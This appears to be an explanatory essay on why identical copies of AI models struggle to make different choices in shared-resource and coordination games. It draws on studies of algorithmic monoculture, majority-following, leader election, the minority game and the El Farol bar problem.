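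Players can benefit from choosing differently even when making the same choice wouldn't cause a failure. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms that use AI to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each firm has places for a quarter of the applicants, and its AI can study either their CVs or their cover letters, which are equally informative. If both firms study the same type of document, they make the same mistakes, and 69% of the people they hire are highly productive. If one studies CVs and the other studies cover letters, the figure rises to 73%.

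### Picking, matching and differing

Ballestero and colleagues then tested how well models and people handle both kinds of game. They gave 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city, a colour or a month, to 301 people and 16 models. There were three versions of the instructions. The first asked only for a valid answer, the second offered a reward only for matching another player of the same kind, and the third offered one only for differing from such a player. People could win a dollar, while the models' prompts only mentioned a reward. The researchers put each request to each model 50 times under each instruction and counted how often two separate answers agreed.

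| Who is answering | Picking freely | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| All pairs of models, on average | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies were better than people at making the same choice and much worse at making different ones. At these rates, 30 copies all trying to choose differently would still form about 117 matching pairs, compared with about 17 among 30 people.

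The study distinguishes primary algorithmic monoculture, the similarity that exists by default when agents have nothing to gain from it, from strategic algorithmic monoculture, the similarity that agents adjust to suit their incentives. In the table, the first is the 58% for copies picking freely, and the second accounts for the rise to 72% and the fall to 27%. Incentives can change the answer completely. When asked for any positive number, the models answered 1 only about 6% of the time, but 79% of the time when they needed to match.

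Pairs of models that agreed more often when picking also tended to agree more often when they were trying to differ. Their written reasoning was usually sensible, and they most often planned to choose something obscure, but copies also share a sense of what is obscure. When trying to differ, the 16 models together chose September for 30% of their months and pentagon for 20% of their shapes. Among people with the same goal, the most common answers were February (17%) and triangle (16%).

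When the researchers asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, the models filled the lists easily, so a shortage of ideas doesn't explain the result. Two copies that used this method agreed 12% of the time. Perfectly random choices from lists of that length would agree less than 2% of the time on average, so the models were still choosing unevenly. When one copy used the list and the other followed the original instruction to differ, they agreed only 4% of the time, as rarely as two people. The copies were no longer in the same position, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from their symmetry.

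Raising the temperature to each model's maximum also reduced agreement, but copies were still worse than people at making different choices, and they became worse at matching. Giving copies the ages, jobs and other traits of real participants didn't close the gap with people either, and telling them that they faced an exact copy lowered their agreement by only two percentage points.

Part of the drop in agreement from 58% to 27% when models were rewarded for differing probably comes from thinking longer rather than from trying to differ. Only the matching and differing prompts included an instruction to think thoroughly. When the researchers added it to the picking prompt, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% in the 14 models still available.

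The models also varied widely around the average. Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself 92% of the time when picking and 93% when it was supposed to differ, so the incentive apparently had no effect. When supposed to differ, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with itself only 11% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%, though none of the 16 models did as well as people. The leading models have changed a great deal since the researchers collected these answers in November 2025, and the wide range among the 16 is another reason not to assume that today's models would also score 27%.

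### How a group can favour what its members don't

In these tests, each player chose without seeing what the others had done. Agents on a shared project usually see some of each other's work, and they can then agree on something none of them preferred at the start.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game, with every agent in a group running the same model. At each step the software drew two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent then learned what its partner had chosen, and its prompt included a record of its last five meetings. The prompt didn't mention a wider group. Even so, with three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by round 15.

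Some groups settled on a letter that every member already favoured, which was A when the list included the whole alphabet. But groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on some letters from the ten-letter list more often than others, even though the agents showed no measurable preference in their first choice.

To find out how this happens, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to Q and M and examined the early choices of agents running Llama 3.1. In 10,000 first choices, M came up 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a preference. Agents almost always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, which favours neither letter. The bias appeared at the third choice, among agents that had failed to match twice. Those that had played Q and then M chose M 55% of the time, while those that had played M and then Q chose it 85% of the time. If the model had treated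 the letters alike, the second group would have chosen Q 55% of the time and M 45%.

Averaged over the likely histories, agents picked M in 56% of third choices. Agents were then a little more likely to meet a partner playing M, so M produced more matches, and each match led both players to choose M again. Testing one agent with no history would not have shown this bias.

The same team (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) later studied group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible sequence of recent meetings, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. Across 11 pairs of words, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents had, or create one where they had none. Given the words "straight" and "gay",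 for instance, a single Llama agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words, and around 10,000 for another. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the study that luck in the first few meetings can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group this luck averages out and the model's slight preference decides the outcome. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs at the smallest group size shown, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. An organisation that tests a system with ten copies may therefore see a variety of outcomes that disappears when it runs a thousand.

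### Following the majority

Agents in the naming game have a reason to match. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed that reason in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Each agent began with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. The software then chose one agent at a time, showed it a list of everyone else's current choices, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Their prompts never told them to agree or to follow the majority, ScienceAlert reported when *Science Advances* published the work in 2026. Most of the ten models still tended to follow the majority.

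A single number, which the researchers call the majority force and write as β, describes how strongly a model does this. Let m be the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second. The probability that the next agent chooses the first option is approximately

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 60% of the group holds the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses that option 55% of the time, and the majority tends to shrink. If β is 1, the figure is about 60%, which leaves the majority where it was. If β is 3, it is 77%, and the majority grows. The same equation describes how the atoms in a simple model of a magnet line up.

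A majority force above 1 produces a lasting majority, but complete agreement requires a stronger force because a few agents keep straying. The threshold for complete agreement is roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Most models' majority force weakens as the group grows, so each has a group size beyond which complete agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they examined. They ran GPT-4 Turbo only once with 1,000 agents, so the evidence at that size is thin.

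The university's press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, posted on AlphaGalileo, compares these limits with the supposed limit of 150 to 200 people for a human group without rigid rules. The comparison is loose because people in those groups have relationships and shared goals, while these agents only read a list and chose between two labels.

The limit may even come from difficulty reading the list. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reanalyses the result and finds that models follow a strong majority, such as 75 to 25, at every group size. They have trouble only when a long list contains a narrow majority, which suggests that they don't detect it. De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, but found no major difference between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks. If the reanalysis is right, an agent given a running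 total instead of a list might follow the majority in much larger groups.

Communication between agents doesn't always produce agreement. In simulations from *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), most of the openly available models formed smaller groups when agents could communicate locally than when they couldn't communicate. With communication, most did no better than agents moving at random, and some did worse.

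The majority-following result suggests that letting copies see one another's choices could increase collisions. ScienceAlert gives the example of agents that write software together and keep using an inefficient function simply because it is already common in the code. Agents that join a task because it is popular would make crowding worse in the same way. But the experiment gave agents no reason to avoid the popular option. When a prompt asks for a different answer, as in *NoveltyBench*, models can use the answers they see to vary their own.

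## Can copies reason their way to different choices?

In the picking experiments, models that had to avoid a partner's answer usually planned to choose something obscure, and their copies made the same plan. A result from 1980 shows that no amount of reasoning can lead copies to different choices if they are identical in every respect.

### Angluin's argument

The computer scientist Dana Angluin studied networks of identical processes, or running programs, that must choose exactly one of themselves as leader. Deciding which agent takes a lock or a task is the same problem. The lecture notes *Leader Election* give a short proof that identical processes in a ring can't solve it if they are deterministic, meaning that the same state and inputs always lead to the same next step.

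Suppose n processes run the same deterministic program. They have no names, and each has two neighbours, so none has a special position. In each round, every process sends messages, receives its neighbours' messages and computes a new state, which is the full contents of its memory.

All the processes start in the same state, s₀. Suppose they are all in the same state, sₖ, after round k. Because they run the same program, they all send the same messages in the next round. Each then receives the same messages, makes the same computation and ends in the same new state, sₖ₊₁. The processes are therefore in the same state as each other after every round, so if one declares itself leader, they all do.

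The proof also holds when every process can communicate with every other, however many messages they send and however sophisticated their program is. Identical agents could spend a thousand rounds debating who should take the lock, and in each round they would all make the same argument at the same time.

Something other than the shared program has to make the processes behave differently. They can draw random numbers, start with different inputs, carry different labels or act at different times. Blanchard and Guerraoui, in *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity?*, show that timing can be enough. If one process receives a message from a neighbour before another process does, their histories differ. Once no two histories match, the processes can compute a unique number for each, provided they have the total number of processes.

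Random numbers don't guarantee a single leader when the processes aren't given the size of the group. In a ring of six, each process might draw the same numbers as the one opposite. Every process would then receive the same messages as it would in a ring of three, so a program that elects one leader in a ring of three would elect two in a ring of six.

Agents built on language models seldom meet Angluin's conditions exactly, because they sample at random and servers answer them at different speeds. But these differences prevent a collision only if they change what the copies choose. One copy may open a file a second later than another, for example, and both may still name their branch "mvp-game-loop".

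### The Platonia dilemma

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described the Platonia dilemma, a puzzle that shows how much random choice can help identical reasoners. A rich eccentric tells 20 people that if exactly one of them replies, that person will get a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The 20 can't talk to one another.

Hofstadter was interested in players who all reason perfectly and know this about each other, and called them superrational. An argument that persuades one of them to reply persuades all 20, and an argument for staying silent silences all 20. The only thing they can usefully settle by reasoning is a probability p with which each of them replies. The chance that exactly one does is

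20 × p × (1 − p)¹⁹,

because any of the 20 can be the one who replies while the other 19 stay silent. The slope of this expression is proportional to 1 − 20p, so the chance is highest when p is 1/20. It then equals (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%. Nobody replies 36% of the time, and two or more people reply 26% of the time.

The 20 people can't beat 38% by reasoning more cleverly, because any argument that ignores who is making it gives them all the same probability p of replying. Labels remove this limit, because if the 20 are numbered and all expect number 1 to reply, they succeed every time. Without labels, a public announcement would help only if it singled somebody out, since otherwise it would be one more input they all share.

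The 38% also depends on the players knowing the size of the group. If 100 people each believed the group had 20 members and replied with probability 1/20, exactly one would reply only 3% of the time. The players also need a real die, because the rolls a language model makes up cluster on certain numbers, so copies that agreed to reply on a 20 might all stay silent.

### Telling a model that it faces a copy

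Superrational players know that they are alike. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, researchers at McGill University recreated this condition by telling each of 13 models that its counterparts ran the same model. Two copies of each model then played each other once, without communicating, in seven types of game with two to ten options per player.

A score of 0 matches the result at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. The researchers used the worst equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy. The best joint outcome scores +1 and the worst −1. For example, suppose two players choose between two options, and each gets a point if their choices differ and nothing if they match. At the equilibrium, both choose by coin toss, so they differ half the time and score 0. Copies score +1 if they always differ, −1 if they always match, and −0.5 if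 they match three times out of four.

Some small models did well when matching was rewarded. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt, where cooperating gives the best result if both players do it but is risky for one who does it alone. Gemma 3 12B and two other Gemma models scored below −0.5 in the game that rewards choosing differently. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in a game where both players want to match but prefer different options, so one has to accept the other's preference.

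The two leading models in the study did much better. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, including the one that rewards players for making different choices.

That score is too high for copies that have nothing to tell them apart. Their best strategy is to choose evenly at random, which scores zero in the simple version of the game. The two instances of GPT-5.6 Luna must have found some difference between them. The researchers call the instances Player 1 and Player 2, but also write that the copies had no player index to break the tie. If the prompt or the layout of the payoffs revealed which player a copy was, a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option" would explain the result. The leading models would then have been better at using a label, which is a real skill, but they would still have needed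 one to coordinate.

In every run the study reports, the models were told about their counterpart, so the results can't show how much the information helped. In the picking experiments, the information made almost no difference.

Larger groups were harder for the models. The 11 models with openly available weights also played in two teams of two or three agents each. In one of these games, the congestion game, everyone gets less as the load on a resource grows. With two options, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.51 in the congestion game, but eight models scored below zero. With three options, nearly every model scored below zero in nearly every team game. The researchers left the two leading models out of the team games because of the cost.

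### Agreeing on who goes first

Knowing that a partner is a copy can even make things worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work together without practice or discussion. In its main game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall, or use a light that Bob can see, which loses no points. A correct guess wins the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also end the game for a reward of a point or less. Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5 points. Using the light could earn 10, but only if both players attach the same meaning to it.

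GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall about 75% of the time when it knew nothing special about Bob, but only about 5% of the time when it was told that Bob was an identical instance. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. The model relied on a convention that it and its copy didn't share. A plausible explanation is that, to each copy, "on" seems the natural signal for whichever animal it is looking at.

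More reasoning had mixed effects in the ordinary version of the game. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often assumed a convention that its partner didn't share. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but did so in 74% of its games at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 11% of its games even at high effort.

This game requires players to agree on a signal rather than make different choices, but dividing labour also depends on a convention, as two other games in the study show. In one, two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel with a stretch too narrow for both, and lose a point for every turn until they have swapped places. Hayler and colleagues based it on a 2024 video of two driverless Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first.

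Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast never failed outright in the tunnel. They averaged −5.58, and the best score in the study was −5, so hesitation barely lowered their score. Copies of GPT-5.2 averaged −8.92. These copies did make different choices, but they had different starting positions and could react to each other's moves.

The tunnel was harder when each model had to write a program in advance to control both players. Claude Opus 4.5's programs scored −5 when one program ran both sides, but averaged −68 when one ran the left side and another ran the right. This is probably because some programs send the left-hand agent first and others send the right-hand agent first. The −68 average comes from only three pairs of programs. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored −5 in the same test. Copies need to share a rule for who does what in order to act differently, and random sampling can make them choose different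 rules.

Hayler and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by instructing models to avoid any action that rests on an arbitrary convention, including a role assignment that could just as well be reversed. The instruction worked in the cat-and-dog game. Two models were tested with copies of themselves, and both removed the wall every time. It failed when agents had to cross a bridge that collapses if two of them stay on it together for too long, because one agent has to lead and only an arbitrary convention can decide which. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast each waited for the other to go first, and their failure rate rose from 14% to 30%.

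### Two agents and eight targets

The ball-collecting test of Yuan and colleagues belongs to a set of tasks called DivvyBench, which includes both kinds of problem. The two agents still have ten steps to clear eight targets without communicating, but the targets may also be areas for drones to survey or places in a home to search. In the Competitive setting, a target still counts only if exactly one agent chooses it. In the Cooperative setting, both agents must choose it in the same step. The Mixed setting has four targets of each kind. The agents succeed only if they clear all eight targets.

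Labeling one agent the Leader and the other the Follower didn't help by itself. At temperature zero, agents with these labels never completed the Competitive task with the balls, and neither did agents with identical prompts. The labels distinguished the agents but didn't specify which balls belonged to each, so both kept reaching for the most obvious ball.

Raising the temperature separates the agents only some of the time. The limit of 7/8 on their chance of differing applies only to the first step. If they succeed, six targets remain, and the limit falls to 5/6, then to 3/4 and 1/2. The chance of finishing in four steps, the fewest possible, is therefore at most

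7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%.

Two agents that chose evenly at random among the remaining targets would need 5.7 steps on average and would finish within the ten-step limit about 98% of the time. A real random number generator would therefore almost solve the Competitive setting. Raising the temperature works much less well, because the model still picks some targets more often than others. Without labels, even agents using the best reasoning method in the study finished only 13% of Competitive episodes at a temperature of 0.7, and 11% at 1. Evenly random choices would also badly hurt performance in the Cooperative setting, where the agents' choices have to match.

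### Why predicting a copy fails

People often avoid collisions through theory of mind, which means predicting what someone else will do and acting on the prediction. Yuan and colleagues gave agents a version of this method in which each agent predicted its partner's next choice, chose the best response, and corrected its beliefs when the prediction was wrong.

When an agent predicts what its copy will do, it repeats its own reasoning, as in the game of heads and tails. If both agents are inclined to take the red ball, each expects the other to take it, so both switch to the blue ball and collide. In the Competitive setting, the agents predicted their partner's choice correctly only about 30% of the time, and seeing the partner's earlier moves didn't improve this. In the Cooperative setting, they were right more than 90% of the time, but agents that made no predictions already did well there.

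The table shows the share of episodes in which agents running at a temperature of 0.7 cleared every target. All the agents had the labels Leader and Follower.

| How the agents choose | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Predict the partner and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

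Prediction helped in the Competitive setting. Even a wrong prediction can help there, because anything that makes the two agents choose differently clears targets. That same effect hurt when the agents had to match. Agents given Hayler and colleagues' instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions averaged 53.3%, worse than with no special method.

### Dividing the work by role

Yuan and colleagues propose Theory of Scene, a method in which the agent ignores what its partner may be thinking. The agent first decides whether the roles already divide the work. If they don't, it works out what each target requires. For targets that need both agents, both should take the first one in a shared order. For targets that only one agent can take, each agent should take the share of the list that belongs to its role.

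Both agents can make the same calculation and still act differently because the last step depends on each agent's label, which is how the method avoids Angluin's result. When Yuan and colleagues gave the two agents identical descriptions at temperature zero, Theory of Scene completed 0.7% of Competitive episodes, or one in 150. It completed 92.7% when the agents were named A0 and A1, and all of them when they were named Leader and Follower. The two pairs of labels carry the same information, so the difference must come from how the model reads the words. "Leader" may suggest more clearly than "A0" who takes the first share.

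In a game where five agents harvest from a shared pool that regrows, the method also raised the average total harvest, from 207 units with prediction to 400. The copies can all make the same choice in this game, since a pool of 100 units can support a harvest of ten by each agent in every round. With 100 agents, identical choices would no longer work, because the fair share would be half a unit and agents can take only whole units. Half of them would have to take one unit and the other half nothing.

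### What the method takes for granted

The prompt supplies much of the solution. Agents are instructed to divide exclusive targets "by role" over a common order, so they apply the researchers' rule rather than discover one. They could do part of the work themselves, since they still completed 83.3% of Competitive episodes without the part of the method that classifies the targets, though only 18% of Mixed ones.

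The rule also leaves some room for disagreement. The Leader might take the first four balls or every other ball, and the Follower might assume a different split. Even with the full method, 15% of steps in the Competitive setting cleared nothing. The agents could recover because they saw that a target was still there and had time to try again. An agent with only one chance to choose would benefit less from the method.

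Both agents also need to see the same list of targets in the same order. With the list reversed for one agent, Theory of Scene still completed 99.3% of Competitive episodes, but its success in the Mixed setting fell to 83.3%. Agents that simply took the most useful action improved from 40.7% to 94.7% in the Competitive setting, because each now started at a different end of the list, but they fell from 96.7% to zero in the Cooperative setting. Reversing a list is therefore an easy way to separate two agents only if they never need to choose the same thing. In open-ended work there may be no list at all. The agents that chose "mvp-game-loop", for example, had to invent both the name and the task.

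The main results come from one fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with its thinking mode switched off. Three other small models gave similar results with the method. But GPT-5.6 Luna's score in the game about differing suggests that a leading model might divide the list without being told how.

However, a model can't produce the label by reasoning. An organisation that starts 30 agents can easily number them. But the people whose AI tools report the same bug to the Linux maintainers on the same day don't know about one another, so nobody can number those tools.

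## Do copies spread out when they compete repeatedly for limited capacity?

Copies without labels might still learn to spread out through experience. If they face the same choice every day, some will be luckier than others, and from then on their contexts will differ. Economists and physicists have studied this kind of repeated competition for over 30 years, mostly by simulating simple programs.

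### The bar and the minority game

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to the bar, which is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult each other and know only how many came in past weeks. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because they will all go if they expect fewer than 60 people and all stay home otherwise.

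Arthur simulated the problem with programs that each held several rules for forecasting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". The programs drew their rules at random from a pool of several dozen. Each week, a program used whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far, and went if the forecast was below 60. Attendance swung from week to week, but it always averaged 60. If too many programs expected a crowd, few went, which made forecasts of low attendance more accurate, so more programs went again.

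Arthur left open what would happen if all the agents held the same rules. Given the same attendance record, all 100 would make the same forecast, so attendance would be 0 or 100 every week. Angluin's argument also applies, because the history is public.

In 1997 the physicists Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced the problem to what they called a minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides at the same time, and those on the less crowded side win a point. With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win. If only 400 choose the winning side, another 100 could have joined them and won too, so large swings in the number of players on each side waste possible wins.

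The players see only which side won in each of the last M rounds. A strategy lists a choice for every possible record of those wins. When M is 3, there are eight possible records and therefore 2⁸, or 256, possible strategies. Each player receives a few strategies at random and uses the one that would have scored best so far.

Selfish players can do better than chance in this game without communicating. According to *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?*, this happens when 2^(M+1) is close to the number of players times the number of strategies each one holds, where M is the number of past rounds in the record. For 1,001 players with five strategies each, M should be about 11. If the record is much shorter, there are too few distinct strategies, so many players act alike.

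Challet and Zhang also tried a form of evolution in which a copy of the best player regularly replaced the worst. The swings in attendance became smaller when each copy swapped one of its strategies for a new one. With perfect copying, clones of the best player filled the population, and there was "tremendous waste". This happened even though two clones could still choose differently, because each one started its own record of which strategies worked after it joined the game.

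### What coin tosses achieve

To judge how well AI agents share a resource, we need to know how well they would do by chance. If N agents compete for C places, each can go with probability p = C/N, so that on average exactly C of them go. With three agents and one place, p is 1/3. There is room for everyone who goes if nobody goes or only one agent does, so the chance of overload is

1 − (2/3)³ − 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 7/27 ≈ 25.9%.

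Four agents compete for two places, and each tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go. Overload occurs when three or four agents go, which happens in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, or 31.25% of the time. The agents could reduce overload further by going less often, but then they would leave more places empty.

These figures assume that the agents choose independently. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' choices, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The variance of total demand is the sum of N individual variances of p(1 − p) and N(N − 1) covariances of r × p(1 − p), so

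variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

With 100 agents and p = 0.5, independent choices give a standard deviation of 5, so demand is usually between 40 and 60. If the correlation r between any two agents' choices is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 25. This happens, for example, if every agent has a 75% chance of going on half of all days and a 25% chance on the other half, with the same days being high or low for all of them. Demand is then about 75 or about 25, and hardly ever near 50. A server with room for 60 would overload about 2% of the time with independent agents and about half the time with these correlated agents.

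A larger group doesn't solve the problem when agents are correlated. For independent agents, the standard deviation falls from 5% of the group with 100 agents to 0.5% with 10,000. With a correlation of 0.25, it stays at about 25%.

### Language models at the bar

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Dhwanil Mori and Neil Johnson ran the bar game 43 times with groups of three or four agents and one or two places. The agents were given the group size, the number of places and the attendance in recent rounds. Each agent scored a point for going when there was room or staying away when there wasn't, and lost one otherwise. With four agents and two places, attendance exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds for larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% for smaller ones such as GPT-3.5. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, the expected rate would have been 31.25%.

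Model size may not explain the gap between the two groups. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that group size, capacity, the agents' assigned personalities and the method of adding randomness also varied between runs, and give no confidence intervals. Personality clearly affected overload. With three agents and one place, overload was 25% when all three were told to be cautious and 89% when all three were told to be optimistic.

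The random baseline is also slightly unfair to the groups of three. Their agents earned points for guessing correctly, and random players would earn the most by going half the time, which overloads a single place in 50% of rounds. This problem doesn't apply to the groups of four, because with two places, going half the time gives both the highest expected score and the 31.25% overload rate.

It's less clear that the agents overloaded the bar by moving together. Groups of three with one shared personality scored between 2.88 and 2.98 on the researchers' diversity measure, where 3 means uncorrelated choices and 1 means identical ones. Many agents went too often, and three independent agents that each go 80% of the time would exceed a capacity of one in about 90% of rounds. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the agents in a group ran the same model. It is better evidence that these models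 misjudged how often to go than that copies synchronise. Johnson (2026) later argued in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that whether more sophisticated agents help or harm depends on the capacity per agent.

Copies of GPT-4o came close to keeping a shared bar from getting too crowded. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 copies at random points on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The agents moved one square at a time, kept short written memories and exchanged messages with others nearby. In ten runs, attendance rose to the threshold and settled slightly above it. When the bar was crowded, agents inside stayed put less often (42.4% of turns, down from 76.5%) and agents outside stayed put more often (81.2%, up from 39.0%).

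These copies were never in the same situation, because they started in different places, read different messages and accumulated different memories. Walking to the bar also took many steps, so they couldn't all arrive or leave at once. Takata and colleagues didn't test these factors separately, so we don't know which mattered most. The prompt also didn't tell agents to avoid crowds, and those that had been inside longest were the least likely to leave. Agents with a stronger reason to avoid crowding might behave quite differently.

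### When too many agents run the better model

A company that adopts a stronger model than its competitors may gain an advantage that disappears once they adopt it too. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested this in *Crowded at the Frontier* with groups of 11 agents playing the minority game for 100 rounds. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent gained a point for choosing the less crowded side and lost one for choosing the other. It saw the last three winning sides and its own recent results.

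Chong and colleagues began with a prediction. Suppose the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side and choose it with probability ½ + ε. The stronger agents detect this and choose the opposite side with probability q. On average, each weaker agent then adds a net 2ε votes to the favoured side, and each stronger agent adds a net 2q − 1 votes to the other. If f is the share of stronger agents, the two pulls balance when 2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f. Solving for f gives the threshold

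f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

The stronger agents tend to be on the less crowded side below this share, but above it they crowd their own side and start to lose.

The researchers estimated ε at 0.039 from groups with only weaker agents, and q at 0.737 from groups with one stronger agent. The threshold is then 0.078/(0.078 + 0.474), or about 0.14, which is between one and two agents in a group of 11.

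The results fit this prediction. A single stronger agent scored 0.11 points more per round than the weaker agents. This advantage disappeared when there were two or three stronger agents, and when there were six, they scored 0.33 points less than the weaker agents. When all 11 agents ran the stronger model, each lost an average of 0.40 points per round. Eleven weaker agents lost 0.26, and 11 agents tossing coins would lose about 0.25.

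Six stronger agents could have kept an advantage of about 0.36 points if they had divided themselves well between the two sides. Instead, their choices had a correlation of 0.25, the same as in the example with 100 agents. Six players out of 11 are a majority, so they lose if they all follow the same rule, whatever it is. Their loss therefore doesn't prove that they were responding cleverly to the weaker agents. Chong and colleagues calculate that a shared rule that ignored the weaker agents would have produced almost the same loss, 0.28 points.

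The sample was small, with one pair of models and one to three runs for each setting. The lone agent's advantage of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so there may have been no advantage. The predicted threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25. The loss for six agents is more convincing, although it comes from only two runs, with losses of 0.25 and 0.41.

Chong and colleagues then gave each agent a private random number between 0 and 1 in every round, which it could use or ignore. With six stronger agents, the correlation between their choices fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but in the single run at this setting they still scored 0.24 points less than the weaker agents. When only one agent was stronger, its advantage disappeared. The agents probably made little use of the number. Only 58% of the stronger model's choices matched an obvious rule, choosing side A when the number is below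 one half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Even agents that used the number well would need to know how much to randomise. A lone stronger agent should keep exploiting the weaker ones without randomising. But if stronger agents make up six-elevenths of the group, they would have to replace about 86% of their choices with coin tosses to stop crowding themselves out, according to the researchers' formula, which assumes a large group. Agents that don't know how many competitors run the same model can't work out the right rate.

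### When feedback helps, and when it sends everyone the same way

Experience should help copies spread out if it gives them different reasons to act. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads each day for 60 days. A trip took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, depending on the share of copies on the same road. An even split would give every copy a 60-minute trip, and choosing by coin toss would average 60.8 minutes.

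Each agent saw the roads it had taken and its travel times for the last five days, and was told to consider how others might react to the same information. The researchers also varied what they broadcast to the whole group.

| Daily broadcast | Share choosing the road that was less crowded the day before | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Both roads' travel times | 69% | 71 minutes |
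| A tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others may follow it | 4% | 95 minutes |

Without a broadcast, the agents' own experience was enough to synchronise them. In one run, the random split on the first day was 21 agents on one road and 29 on the other, and it reversed on the second day. On the third day, everyone on the slower road switched, but only two agents switched the other way, so 48 ended up on the same road. After that, nearly everyone changed roads every morning. The agents began with different experiences, but the rule "leave the slow road" soon put nearly all of them on the same road, where they had the same experience.

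The tip worked best because only about half the agents followed it. With the added warning, almost all of them avoided the recommended road and crowded the other. When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut their trip from 95 minutes to 26 by being the only one to switch. The researchers extended the ten runs to 100 days, and the crowding persisted in all of them. The agents had predicted that others would follow the tip, which is one step in the regress that traps players of the heads-and-tails game, and they all stopped at that step.

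A broadcast therefore helps when it moves about half the group, and more information can make things worse. Adding the previous day's travel times to the plain tip raised the average trip from 64 minutes to 80. Giving agents different information can help. In groups of 20, the average trip took 95 minutes when everyone received the tip and warning, and 71 minutes when everyone received only the travel times. It fell to 65 minutes when five agents received the tip and warning and the other 15 received only the travel times.

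The strength of the response depends on the model. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also followed the tip less often after the warning, but they didn't lock onto one road. Groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split whether they were given the travel times or the tip and warning. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' averaged 80.

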